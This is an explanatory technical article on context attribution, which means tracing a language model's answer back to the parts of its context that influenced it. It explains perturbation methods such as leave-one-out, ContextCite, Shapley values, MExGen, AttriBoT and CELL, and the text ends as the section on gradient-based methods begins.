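# Context attribution for language model answers: perturbation-based and gradient-based methods

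## What it means to trace an answer to its context

Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of the text given to a language model led it to write a particular statement. That text might be a news article to summarise, a set of search results, or a contract pasted into a chat window. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defines a context attribution method as a function that scores each piece of the text for its importance to the response. Perturbation methods compute these scores by changing or removing pieces of the text and measuring how the output changes. Gradient methods use the model's internals to calculate how sensitive the output is to each piece, without changing the text.

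### How a model writes an answer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A response of two hundred tokens takes two hundred of these steps. The input at each step consists of the instructions, the documents, the question and the response so far.

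The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Products of many numbers below one become tiny, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. If a model gives the two tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the answer has a probability of 0.4, and its log-probability is −0.693 plus −0.223, or −0.916. The closer a log-probability is to zero, the more likely the text.

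*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a response without regenerating it, by feeding the original tokens back into the model and reading off the log-probability of each. An investigator can therefore calculate how likely the model would have been to write that exact answer if a document had been missing.

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training. Gradient methods depend on embeddings because numbers, unlike words, can be changed by tiny amounts. For example, we can change each number in the embedding of "black" by a thousandth and measure how much the log-probability changes.

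Models get much of the text they work from through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search system finds passages that seem relevant to the question, and software places them in the prompt with the question. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) describe one such pipeline, ALCE, in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. It retrieves 100 passages, keeps the few most relevant and adds an instruction to cite the passages used. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. Retrieval shows which passages were available, but not which parts of them influenced the output, as Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) point out in *AttriBoT*.

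### Sources, statements and scores

The context, written $C$, is the text supplied with a question $Q$. A source is any unit of the context that receives a score: a document, a sentence, a phrase, even a single token. A statement is an unbroken run of tokens in the response, from $r_i$ to $r_j$, that someone wants to explain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues write its probability as

$$p(r_i, \ldots, r_j \mid C, Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

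which is the probability of the statement given the context, the question and the response so far. Its logarithm is a sum with one term for each token of the statement:

$$\sum_{t=i}^{j} \log p(r_t \mid C, Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{t-1})$$

The simplest attribution score, called leave-one-out, is the drop in a statement's log-probability when one source is deleted from the context. If deleting one sentence lowers the log-probability from −0.9 to −4.6, that sentence had made the statement about forty times as likely.

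The last part of the condition, the response so far, is easy to overlook. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, uses the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The three French words before "noir" help to predict it, while the English word "black" accounts for its meaning, so the correct attribution depends on which of these is being asked about. Nguyen tested the open model OLMoE-1B-7B on 120 questions, counting both the question and the model's own earlier words as possible sources, and found that the earlier words received 29% of the attribution and the question 25%. Concluding from this that the prompt hardly mattered would be what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

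Context attribution avoids the fallacy by holding the response so far fixed and assigning credit only to the context. But if a source shaped the first sentence of an answer, and that sentence shaped the third, an attribution of the third sentence gives the source no credit for this indirect influence.

### Cause and support

A model's context might include a medicine leaflet that reads, "Adults may take two tablets a day. Children under twelve must not take this medicine." Suppose the model misreads it and tells a parent that a child of eight may take two tablets a day. The leaflet caused this claim, since the model would probably never have made it otherwise, but the leaflet does not support the claim.

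Contributive attribution means finding the sources that caused a model to write a statement, while corroborative attribution means finding sources that support the statement, whether or not the model used them. In the leaflet case, a corroborative method should find nothing, which is a useful warning. A contributive method should find the sentences that the model misread, which helps someone correct the claim. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use the example of a misread fact to explain why they study causes.

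The two terms come from Worledge and colleagues, who used "contributive" for the influence of training data, meaning how the output would differ if the model had never trained on a given document. Answering the same kind of question about context takes far less computation, because removing a passage from a prompt requires no retraining. Worledge and colleagues also note that corroboration does not depend on the model. If a different model had written the same sentence, the same documents would support it, even though what caused that model to write it could be entirely different.

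The opposite mismatch can occur when a passage supports a claim that the model would have made without it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a passage stating that a certain command works in version 1 of the programming library pandas. A model may already have this fact in its parametric memory, which is what it knows from training. If so, deleting the passage changes the answer little, and the passage scores near zero. A low score can therefore mean either that the source was irrelevant or that it was correct but redundant.

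Trinh and colleagues tested how much attribution changes when a model has already learned some of the relevant knowledge. They compared the rankings that four attribution methods gave to passages before and after fine-tuning, a further round of training that added some of that knowledge to the model. On Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the overlap between the two rankings was between 0.36 and 0.43, where 1 would mean an identical order. They count this as a failure of the methods, but whether it is one depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Once a model knows a fact, deleting a passage that contains it changes the answer less, so a score meant to capture the effect of the text should fall. The methods fail only if the score is supposed to show whether the *knowledge* in the passage contributed to the answer, which is what Trinh and colleagues want and what someone checking an answer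 against its documents may also want.

### Why a model's own citation is something else

Many assistants attach citations to their answers, but the model writes these citations itself, so they are not necessarily attributions. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature in which the model outputs each citation in a standard format and software then converts it into quoted text and a location. Anthropic guarantees that the citations contain valid pointers to the supplied documents, which rules out invented references. The cited passage may still not have influenced the claim, since a model could write a sentence from parametric memory and then cite a passage that happens to agree.

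*Context or Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, whether the accompanying document supports that answer or is irrelevant. When asked where the answer came from, the model names the context in the first case and its own knowledge in the second. These explanations may be true, but we can't tell from the answers alone, because they are the same in both cases.

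Researchers can measure the gap by comparing the model's account with an independent measure of influence. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) uses this comparison to define an omission as a piece of text that influenced the answer but that the model did not list, and a false attribution as a piece that the model listed but that had no influence. Contributive methods try to supply the independent measure. Their advantage over a written citation is that anyone with the model can test their results, because removing a source that led to the response should change the response substantially.

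### Levels of access

The methods someone can run depend on how much of the model they can access. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels of access, two "black-box" (outputs only) and two "white-box" (internals as well).

| Access | What the user can obtain | What this permits | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | The wording of each response | Change the context, generate again, compare the texts | CELL, MExGen |
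| Text with probabilities | The log-probabilities of output tokens as well | Change the context, measure how likely the original response remains | MExGen, ContextCite |
| Gradients | Derivatives of the output with respect to the input | Measure sensitivity to each token's embedding | Token Highlighter, gradient norms |
| Attention | Internal weights that link output tokens to input tokens | Add up the weight on each source | None in ICX360 |

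ICX360 is an open-source Python toolkit, developed mainly at IBM Research, for explaining a model's output in terms of its prompt. It contains three methods. MExGen scores parts of the input by perturbing them, CELL searches for a small edit to the prompt that changes the response in some chosen respect, and Token Highlighter uses gradients. The methods share several components. A segmenter splits text into sentences, phrases or words, and infillers write replacement text for pieces that a method removes. Scalarizers turn a generated response into a number, such as its similarity to the original response, so that methods working from text alone have something to measure. An evaluator perturbs the input in order of the scores and records how the output changes.

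Wei and colleagues compare their toolkit, ICX360, with six other toolkits and methods on five features, and report that only theirs has all five. The comparison is not entirely fair, because they mark ContextCite as unable to explain a full generation, while Cohen-Wang and colleagues define that method for an entire response before narrowing it to selected statements.

Wei and colleagues' scheme has three dimensions, including access and input granularity, which is the size of the sources. If whole documents are scored, the reader still has to find the relevant line, while scoring tokens splits words into fragments that mean little alone. Perturbation methods also need more model runs when the units are smaller. One of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples has a context of 98 sentences, so leave-one-out needs 98 extra runs, and going word by word would take many more. MExGen scores large units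 first and then divides some of them, while Token Highlighter scores tokens and averages the scores over phrases or sentences.

Output granularity is how much of the output each explanation covers. Some methods explain one output token at a time, so the user must either pick a token or reconcile a separate map for each. All three methods in ICX360 explain a longer span, typically between a few words and a sentence.

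### What works on a closed commercial model

People who use a commercial model over the internet cannot get its gradients or attention weights, and probabilities are becoming scarce as well. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* guide tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which is possible with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists log-probabilities among the fields that its compatibility interface ignores. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Google's Gemini, but when a developer asked on Google's forum why newer versions did not return them (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), the reply was that the 3.X models no longer do so and that this is intended.

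Even when log-probabilities are available, they may be the wrong ones. The function in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* returns them for the tokens the model has just generated. Leave-one-out and ContextCite need the log-probability of the original answer under an altered context, which differs whenever the model words its new answer differently.

The remaining methods, CELL and the text-only form of MExGen, need only the model's text output. The user removes or rewrites part of the prompt, asks again and compares the answers. This works on any model that accepts a prompt, but it is less precise, because a model that samples its tokens may word an answer differently on two runs with identical input. The result also depends on which similarity measure the scalarizer uses.

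Another option is to compute the scores on an open model that stands in for the closed one. Liu and colleagues found that small models gave attributions similar to those of a much larger model from the same family. For example, they used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters in place of one with 70 billion. A closed model may have no open model in its family, though, and the scores would then describe the stand-in rather than the closed model.

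### What the scores measure, and how to test them

Coloured highlighting over a document can look persuasive even when the scores behind it are wrong. Researchers define an explanation's faithfulness as how accurately it reflects what influenced the model, not how convincing it looks. Judging faithfulness requires knowing what each family of methods measures and which tests can show whether those measurements are correct.

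Perturbation and gradient scores measure different effects, so they may disagree. A perturbation score records the effect of a real and often large change, such as removing a whole sentence, by running the model on the altered text. A gradient score describes the effect of a tiny change to the text the model originally received.

Researchers have tested attribution scores by deleting high-scoring text, asking readers for their opinion, comparing the scores with evidence marked by human annotators, editing facts, planting text and weakening suspect words. To choose among these tests, Nguyen proposes that a test should change only the text that was eligible for credit, hold everything else fixed, and measure the effect on the same quantity that the scores are meant to explain. Deletion fits this rule well, but Trinh and colleagues object that deletion tests, like attribution methods based on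 deletion, cannot detect a passage that supports an answer the model could give without it. Comparison with annotated evidence can detect such a passage, but annotators mark text that supports the answer, and a method can find that text without finding what caused the model to give the answer.

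## How perturbation methods score the context

Perturbation methods differ in how much text they remove at a time, how many model runs they need, and how they turn the results into scores.

### Removing one source at a time

Leave-one-out deletes each source in turn. If $s_1, \ldots, s_d$ are the sources and $R$ is the statement, and we leave the response so far out of the notation, the score of source $s_i$ is

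$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \{s_i\}, Q)$$

where $C \setminus \{s_i\}$ is the context without that source. A positive score means that the source made the statement more likely. A negative score means that the statement would have been more likely without it, which can happen when a passage contradicts the statement.

The calculation takes one run on the full context and one for each of the $d$ sources, or $d+1$ in all. Each run computes the log-probability of every token in the original response without generating new text, so the same runs can score any statement in the response.

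A longer context needs more runs, and each run takes longer because the model has more text to process. Liu and colleagues estimate the work as $2PTd(d-1)$ arithmetic operations for a model with $P$ parameters and a context of $d$ sources of $T$ tokens each, so doubling the number of sources roughly quadruples the work. Contexts can run to hundreds of sentences. In the sample that Cohen-Wang and colleagues drew from TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the average article had 166 sentences and the longest had 872.

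The compute that leave-one-out requires is one reason to look for other methods. Another is that it removes only one source at a time, so it can't measure the effect of removing two together.

### ContextCite: removing half the context at random

ContextCite builds on LIME, a 2016 method for explaining classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories such as "spam" and "not spam". LIME repeatedly switches off random features of an input, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from the features left on. This model adds up one weight for each feature present, so a feature's weight measures its importance. It is called a surrogate model because it is a simple stand-in for the classifier.

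Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat the sources in a context as the features. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Toss a coin for each source to decide whether to keep it. The result is an ablation vector $v$, a list of ones (keep) and zeros (remove). For a context of four sentences, $v = (1, 0, 1, 1)$ removes the second.
2. Run the model on the remaining text and record $f(v)$, the probability of the original statement.
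3. Convert this probability to a logit, $g(v) = \log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)}$.
4. Repeat with new coin tosses until there are $n$ results, then fit a linear model that predicts $g(v)$ from $v$.
5. Use the weight of each source as its attribution score.

The third step uses logits because they can take any value, as a linear model's predictions can, while probabilities must lie between 0 and 1. A probability of 0.5 becomes a logit of 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.01 becomes −4.6. A source with a weight of 3 raises the logit by 3 when present, which multiplies the odds of the statement by about 20. Long statements usually have tiny probabilities, so their logits almost equal their log-probabilities, and ContextCite's weights are on nearly the same scale as leave-one-out scores.

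The fourth step uses a form of regression called LASSO, which chooses the weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g(v_i) - b - w \cdot v_i\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_j|$$

The first term measures how badly the linear model predicts the results. The second is a penalty that grows with the size of the weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength (0.01 in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments). A source gets a weight of exactly zero unless it improves the predictions by enough to outweigh the penalty, so the model is sparse, meaning that most of its weights are zero.

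In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Two of those sentences had most of the influence. When the researchers plotted the results of random ablations, the points fell into four clusters, depending on whether the context included both sentences, only the first, only the second, or neither. Removing both lowered the logit by about as much as the two separate effects added together. A linear model assumes that effects add in this way, so its predictions were accurate.

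The effects of removing different parts of the context do not always add up. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding back a few ablations when fitting the model, then checking whether it predicts the results of those ablations. If it doesn't, the user has reason to distrust the scores.

### Why 32 runs can cover 98 sentences

ContextCite needed only 32 ablations for the Antarctica example, about a third of what leave-one-out would take. Ordinary regression would need more, because a linear model of 98 sentences has 98 weights and a constant to estimate, and each ablation supplies one equation. With 99 unknowns and 32 equations, infinitely many sets of weights fit the results perfectly, and ordinary regression has no basis for choosing among them.

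LASSO gets around this by favouring solutions in which most weights are zero, which works if only a few sentences matter. To check whether that is the case, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time and counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed a statement's probability by a factor of at least two. They tested news summaries and answers to search queries, both written by Llama-3-8B. Most statements had only a handful of relevant sentences, even when the context was long.

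Because a coin toss decides whether each sentence is included in a run, each sentence is present in about 16 of the 32 runs and missing from the rest. Every run therefore provides some evidence about all 98 sentences, whereas a leave-one-out run provides evidence about only one. If the statement becomes unlikely in exactly the runs that omit sentence 40, another sentence could be the real cause only if its coin tosses matched sentence 40's in all 32 runs. For any given sentence, the chance of that is about one in four billion.

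Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a theorem showing that if $k$ of the $d$ sources matter, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to $k \log d$. With two relevant sentences, doubling the context from 98 sentences to 196 raises $k \log d$ only from 9.2 to 10.6. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so it doesn't give the figure of 32 ablations, which comes from experiments. In their deletion benchmarks, 32 ablations were enough to match or beat the alternatives, and using up to 256 could improve the scores further.

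By this formula, the number of runs needed is proportional to $k$, so 32 runs will be too few when $k$ is large. A sentence that sums up an entire report and draws on thirty of its sentences needs about fifteen times as many runs as one that draws on two. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found that scores for single words predicted the effects of removal less well than scores for sentences did. They suggest this is because a statement may depend on many separate words, and because words depend on one another more strongly than sentences do.

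### Shapley values

A different way to share out credit comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing what a team has earned among its members. Applied to a context, the rule starts with no sources and adds them one at a time in some order. Each source gets credit for the change in output when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders:

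$$\phi_i = \sum_{A \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(d - |A| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(A \cup \{i\}) - f(A)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the full set of sources, $A$ is a set of sources added before source $i$, and $f(A)$ is the output when the model is given only those sources. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the sources in $A$ come before source $i$. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output with the full context and the output with none.

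Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every subset of the sources. For 98 sentences, that means $2^{98}$ runs, or about $3 \times 10^{29}$. SHAP, a 2017 method, made Shapley values popular in machine learning, and one version of it, Kernel SHAP, estimates them with a LIME-style regression. The regression gives the most weight to ablations that keep nearly all or nearly none of the sources. With ten sources, an ablation that keeps nine gets 70 times as much weight as one that keeps five.

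Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared this weighting with the one they use in ContextCite, which counts every ablation equally. Equal weighting was better at finding the most influential sources, especially when there were few ablations. However, the resulting scores are not Shapley values and need not add up to any particular total.

### MExGen: long documents and text-only models

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adapted LIME and SHAP to long documents and to models that return only text. Its framework, MExGen, combines a scalarizer that turns each output into a number, an algorithm that turns those numbers into scores, and a procedure for moving from large units of text to small ones.

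When the model's probabilities are available, the scalarizer is the average log-probability of the tokens in the original output. For an original output $y$ of $\ell$ tokens and an altered input $x$, it is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

A two-token answer with a total log-probability of −0.916 has a value of −0.458, the average per token. Averaging keeps long outputs from producing larger numbers just because they have more tokens. The formula needs a probability for every token of the original output, including tokens that have become very unlikely under the altered input, so a service that returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens may not be enough.

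When only text is available, the model writes a new output for each altered input, and the scalarizer measures how similar the new output is to the original. MExGen offers several similarity measures. One compares embeddings of the two texts, while BERTScore matches the texts token by token. BARTScore uses a second language model to calculate how likely the original output would be, given the new one. Another measure estimates whether the original output logically implies the new one. These measures rely on small auxiliary models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, so running the model under study still takes most of the compute.

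Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate the process by asking a model where Beyoncé was born and giving it a passage about her. With the full passage, the model answers, "She was born and raised in Houston." When they remove the words "and raised", the answer becomes "She was born in Houston", which gets a similarity of 0.4 in their illustration. When they remove everything after the first sentence, the model replies that the answer is not in the context, and the similarity falls to 0.01. "She was born in Houston" answers the question as well as the original does, yet it loses more than half the similarity. A text-only score can therefore assign considerable importance to words that affected only a side detail. In one of their experiments, on news summaries by the small model DistilBART, rankings based on text similarity correlated at only 0.43 to 0.58 with rankings based on log-probabilities.

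#### C-LIME

MExGen can use leave-one-out to compute scores, or either of two other algorithms, C-LIME and L-SHAP. C-LIME, like ContextCite, fits a linear model to the results of ablations. It chooses weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi(z_i)\,\big(w \cdot z_i - S(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda R(w)$$

where $z_i$ lists the units that are present in the altered input $x_i$, $\pi$ sets how much each ablation counts, and $R$ is an optional penalty such as the one in LASSO.

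The "C" in C-LIME marks two constraints. The number of ablations is a small multiple of the number of units, typically five or ten, whereas LIME by default uses thousands however short the text is. Each ablation also removes only a few units, at most two or three in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments. They left out the sparsity penalty so that every unit would receive a score, but without an assumption of sparsity, the regression needs more runs than there are units. C-LIME with ten ablations per unit needs about ten times as many runs as leave-one-out, while ContextCite can need a third as many.

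The limit on removals reflects a disagreement about which contexts are worth testing. In C-LIME, Monteiro Paes and colleagues keep close to the original input, citing earlier work in which this made LIME's scores more accurate. A typical ContextCite run removes half the text, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues defend because a linear model often still predicts the results well. So a C-LIME score measures what a sentence adds when nearly all the rest of the document is present, while a ContextCite score measures what it adds on average when about half is missing. Someone asking why a model gave an answer from a complete document wants something closer to the C-LIME score.

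#### L-SHAP

L-SHAP approximates Shapley values by assuming that a unit interacts mainly with the text around it. For each unit $s$, it considers only a neighbourhood $N_s$ of $M$ units on either side, and removes at most $K$ of these neighbours at once:

$$\xi_s = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{A \subseteq N_s,\ |A| \le K} \binom{|N_s|}{|A|}^{-1} \big[S(x^{(A)}) - S(x^{(A \cup \{s\})})\big]$$

Here $x^{(A)}$ is the input with the units in $A$ removed. With $M = 1$ and $K = 2$, the settings for the larger models, a unit has two neighbours. L-SHAP measures the effect of removing the unit with both neighbours present, with only the left one missing, with only the right one missing, and with both missing. It averages the two results with one neighbour missing, then takes the mean of that average and the other two results. The number of runs grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of doubling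 with each added unit.

The assumption makes sense for words in a phrase, but less so for passages that a search system has retrieved from different documents, because two passages on the same point may be far apart in the prompt.

#### From sentences to phrases and words

MExGen first scores sentences or paragraphs, then splits only the important ones into smaller pieces and scores the text again. It rescales the first scores to run from −1 to 1 and splits the sentences or paragraphs that score above a threshold and rank among the top few. For DistilBART's summaries, Monteiro Paes and colleagues split up to three sentences into phrases of at most about ten words. For questions about a single paragraph, they split only the top-scoring sentence, into words.

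Suppose a document has 20 sentences with five phrases each. At ten runs per unit, scoring all 100 phrases would take 1,000 runs. Scoring the 20 sentences first takes 200 runs. Splitting the three highest-scoring sentences into phrases then leaves 17 sentences and 15 phrases, which take another 320 runs, for a total of 520. The saving grows with the length of the document, because the number of sentences to split stays the same.

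For larger models, including Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V3, Monteiro Paes and colleagues reduce computation further by using plain leave-one-out on sentences and C-LIME and L-SHAP only on phrases. A sentence that leave-one-out scores too low is then unlikely to be split into phrases, however good the second-round algorithm is.

### When two passages state the same fact

Leave-one-out overlooks some sentences because of repetition. Search results often contain the same fact several times, and a model may need to read it only once. Suppose two passages, A and B, state the same fact, and the model gives the right answer if at least one of them is present. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 if the passage is present and 0 if it is missing. The output is

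$$f(a, b) = \min(1, a + b)$$

| Passage A | Passage B | Output | Prediction of the linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Missing | 0 | 0.25 |
| Present | Missing | 1 | 0.75 |
| Missing | Present | 1 | 0.75 |
| Present | Present | 1 | 1.25 |

Leave-one-out starts with both passages present and removes one. The output stays at 1, so A scores $1 - 1 = 0$, and B scores 0 for the same reason. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that neither passage contributed to the answer, although the answer disappears when both are removed.

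A passage's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two possible orders of adding A and B. Whichever passage is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each passage has a Shapley value of 0.5.

A linear fit over all four rows, with no penalty, gives the same result. The output averages 1 when A is present and 0.5 when A is missing, so A has a weight of 0.5, as does B. The constant is 0.25. The fit is wrong by 0.25 in every row (last column), because no sum of separate effects can reproduce an output that needs only one of two passages. The weights are still useful, but the errors indicate that the passages interact.

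So a leave-one-out score of zero is not evidence that a passage is irrelevant. To see the effect of a repeated fact, a method must sometimes remove every copy at once, and this gets harder as the number of copies grows:

| Copies of the fact | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley value, each | Linear fit over all ablations, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

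When the context repeats a fact, Shapley values divide the credit evenly among the copies, but the weights in the linear fit shrink much faster as the number of copies grows, because a random ablation rarely removes every copy. With five copies, one ablation in 32 removes all of them on average. If ContextCite runs 32 ablations, there is about a 36% chance that none of them removes the fact completely, and the scores then can't reflect its influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues name repeated information as a likely cause of failure.

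C-LIME and L-SHAP can also miss repeated facts because they limit which units are removed together. If C-LIME removes at most three units at a time, a fact stated in four units always remains in the context, and those units score no differently from irrelevant ones. L-SHAP can detect two adjacent copies of a fact, but it gives both a score of zero if they are at opposite ends of the context.

Shapley values and the weights of a linear fit can also be the same whether two passages repeat each other or are both needed. Suppose passage A names a film's director, passage B gives the director's birthplace, and the output is 1 only if both are present. Both methods again give each passage 0.5. Leave-one-out gives each passage 1 here, but 0 when they repeat the same fact. Leave-one-out is therefore worth computing even alongside a more sophisticated method, because a passage with a high Shapley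 value and a leave-one-out score near zero probably has a duplicate in the context.

None of these methods helps if the second copy is in the model's parametric memory, since every score is then zero.

### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Liu and colleagues built AttriBoT, a system that combines four shortcuts to approximate leave-one-out faster. They tested the shortcuts on answers to questions about supplied documents, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 as the main model.

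The first shortcut is to reuse earlier calculations. A language model's internal results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so deleting the thirtieth sentence doesn't change the results for the first 29. Storing and reusing such results saves about half the work in theory, and it made the calculation about 1.6 times faster in practice. The scores stay the same apart from small rounding differences.

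The second is to score paragraphs first and then score sentences only in the best ones. For a context of ten paragraphs with five sentences each, deleting each paragraph in turn takes ten runs. If the user keeps the top two paragraphs, scoring their sentences takes another ten runs on a much shorter text, and the total work is about 4.5 times less than for 50 separate deletions. This relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The correlation between the two was 0.97 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. MExGen also works from large units to small ones, but it leaves the unimportant sentences in the context, whereas AttriBoT drops the low-scoring paragraphs before scoring sentences. AttriBoT's final scores therefore apply to a shorter context than the one the model was originally given.

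The third shortcut is to use a small proxy model. The large model writes the answer, and a smaller model from the same family calculates how likely that answer is with each source missing. Deleting a source has to change the likelihood similarly in both models, but the proxy need not be able to write the answer itself. On HotpotQA, the scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and a 1-billion-parameter version reached 0.88. In theory, the speed-up equals the ratio of the model sizes, which is about 9 for the larger proxy and 70 for the smaller one. Proxies from a different family, such as Mistral 7B, were somewhat less accurate.

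In the fourth approach, the proxy scores every source, and the large model then scores only those the proxy ranked highest. Liu and colleagues found that the top ten sources from the 8-billion-parameter proxy included 85% of the sources that the large model scored unusually high.

Together the shortcuts can make attribution more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out and about 30 times faster than generating the answer. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy with mean average precision, which is 1 when all the correct sources are at the top of the ranking and falls as other sources move above them. At a 300-fold speed-up, mean average precision dropped by 10% when the correct sources were the sentences that human annotators had marked in HotpotQA. But AttriBoT is meant to reproduce the large model's scores, and Liu and colleagues report that its rankings agreed less well with those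 scores than with the annotations, so the 10% figure understates the loss of accuracy.

Even a perfect approximation would have the same problem with repeated facts as leave-one-out. Scoring paragraphs first helps a little, since deleting a paragraph removes both copies of a fact if the paragraph contains both, but the sentence scores in the second round are zero again. Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates before computing scores. Duplicates are easy to remove when two passages have the same wording, but harder when they express the same fact differently. It is best to remove them before the model writes its answer, because otherwise the scores are for a context that the model was never given.

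### Changing the prompt until the answer changes

All the methods so far give each source a number. CELL, the method that Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, propose, instead produces an example of a slightly different prompt that would have led to a different answer. This is a contrastive explanation. If $x_0$ is the original prompt, CELL searches for a new prompt $x$ that solves

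$$\text{minimise } \text{distance}(x_0, x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g\big(x_0, y(x_0), y(x)\big) \ge \delta$$

where $y(x)$ is the model's response to a prompt, $g$ measures how far the new response differs in the respect the user cares about, and $\delta$ is the smallest difference that counts. For example, $g$ can measure whether the new response contradicts the old one or is less helpful.

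The search replaces short runs of words in the prompt with text from a second model, sends each edited prompt to the model under study and scores the response. The simple version tries every possible replacement, keeps the best one and repeats. For long prompts, CELL splits a fixed number of model calls between new edits to the original prompt and further edits to prompts that look promising. Neither version is guaranteed to find the smallest possible change.

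Wei and colleagues apply CELL to the prompt "What is the best way to get from New York to Los Angeles?", which the model answers with "Airline". After ten calls, CELL replaces "way" with "price", and the model answers "$1,099". The edit is small, but it changes the question, so the new answer shows that the model responded to the word "way" and reveals little about why it recommended flying over driving. Luss and colleagues give a more revealing example, using a question about right-wing conservatism. With "right-wing" removed, Llama 3.1 8B gave the opposite answer, which suggests that this one description had determined the response.

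On 500 prompts about moral questions, CELL found a less preferable response from Llama 3.1 8B for 89 to 95% of them, depending on how many words it replaced at a time. It found a contradictory response for only 58 to 71%. Other models judged whether responses were less preferable or contradictory, so some of these contrasts may be judging errors.

### Deleting, masking or rewriting

A perturbation method also needs a rule for what replaces the text it removes. ContextCite and MExGen normally delete the text without replacing it, which is simple and adds no new information. But deletion can change the meaning of the remaining text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example with three sentences: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York ..." In the full text, "he" refers to Charlie. Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John, which makes the third sentence false. The deleted sentence's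 score then includes any effect this change in meaning has on the answer.

Such accidents become more common as a method removes more text, since a passage missing half its sentences will contain many pronouns that refer to nothing or to the wrong person. This supports C-LIME's limit on removals, although the same limit makes repeated facts harder to detect. In HotpotQA, where each document has a title, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept the title as long as at least one sentence of the document remained, so that the model could still tell what the sentence was about.

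Masking replaces the removed text with a fixed string, such as a row of dots. This shows the model that something is missing, which may stop it from reading two unrelated sentences as connected. But the placeholder is also unnatural, so a model might comment on the gap or treat the document as damaged, and the score would then include that reaction.

In rewriting, a second model fills the gap with new text, as in CELL. The result usually reads naturally, which matters most for single words, because deleting one often leaves an ungrammatical sentence. But if the second model replaces "Boston" with "Chicago", the answer may change because of the new claim rather than the loss of the original one. If it writes "Boston" again, or a synonym of the missing word, the answer may stay the same and the word will look unimportant.

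Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried filling gaps with words chosen by BERT, an older language model, and found no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string. For now, there is little reason to rewrite the context when scoring sources. Deletion is safest for passages from separate documents, which usually make sense on their own. It is riskier for sentences in a continuous text, and especially for words, so it makes sense to read a few of the altered contexts before trusting the scores.

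## How gradient and attention methods score the context

Gradient and attention methods compute their scores from the model's internals rather than by altering the context, so in practice the user needs a model with downloadable weights.

### The gradient of a statement

The log-probability of a statement depends on the embedding of every token in the context. If $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, the gradient for that token is

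$$g_i = \nabla_{x_i} \log p(R \mid C, Q)$$

The gradient has one entry for each number in the embedding. Each entry is the rate at which the log-probability changes as that number increases.

Real embeddings contain thousands of numbers, but suppose the embedding of "black" has only two, 0.5 and −0.2, and its gradient is (3, −4). Increasing the first number by 0.001 raises the statement's log-probability by about 0.003, and increasing the second by 0.001 lowers it by about 0.004. In general, a small change $\delta$ to the embedding changes the log-probability by about $g_i \cdot \delta$, the sum of each number in the gradient times the matching number in $\delta$.

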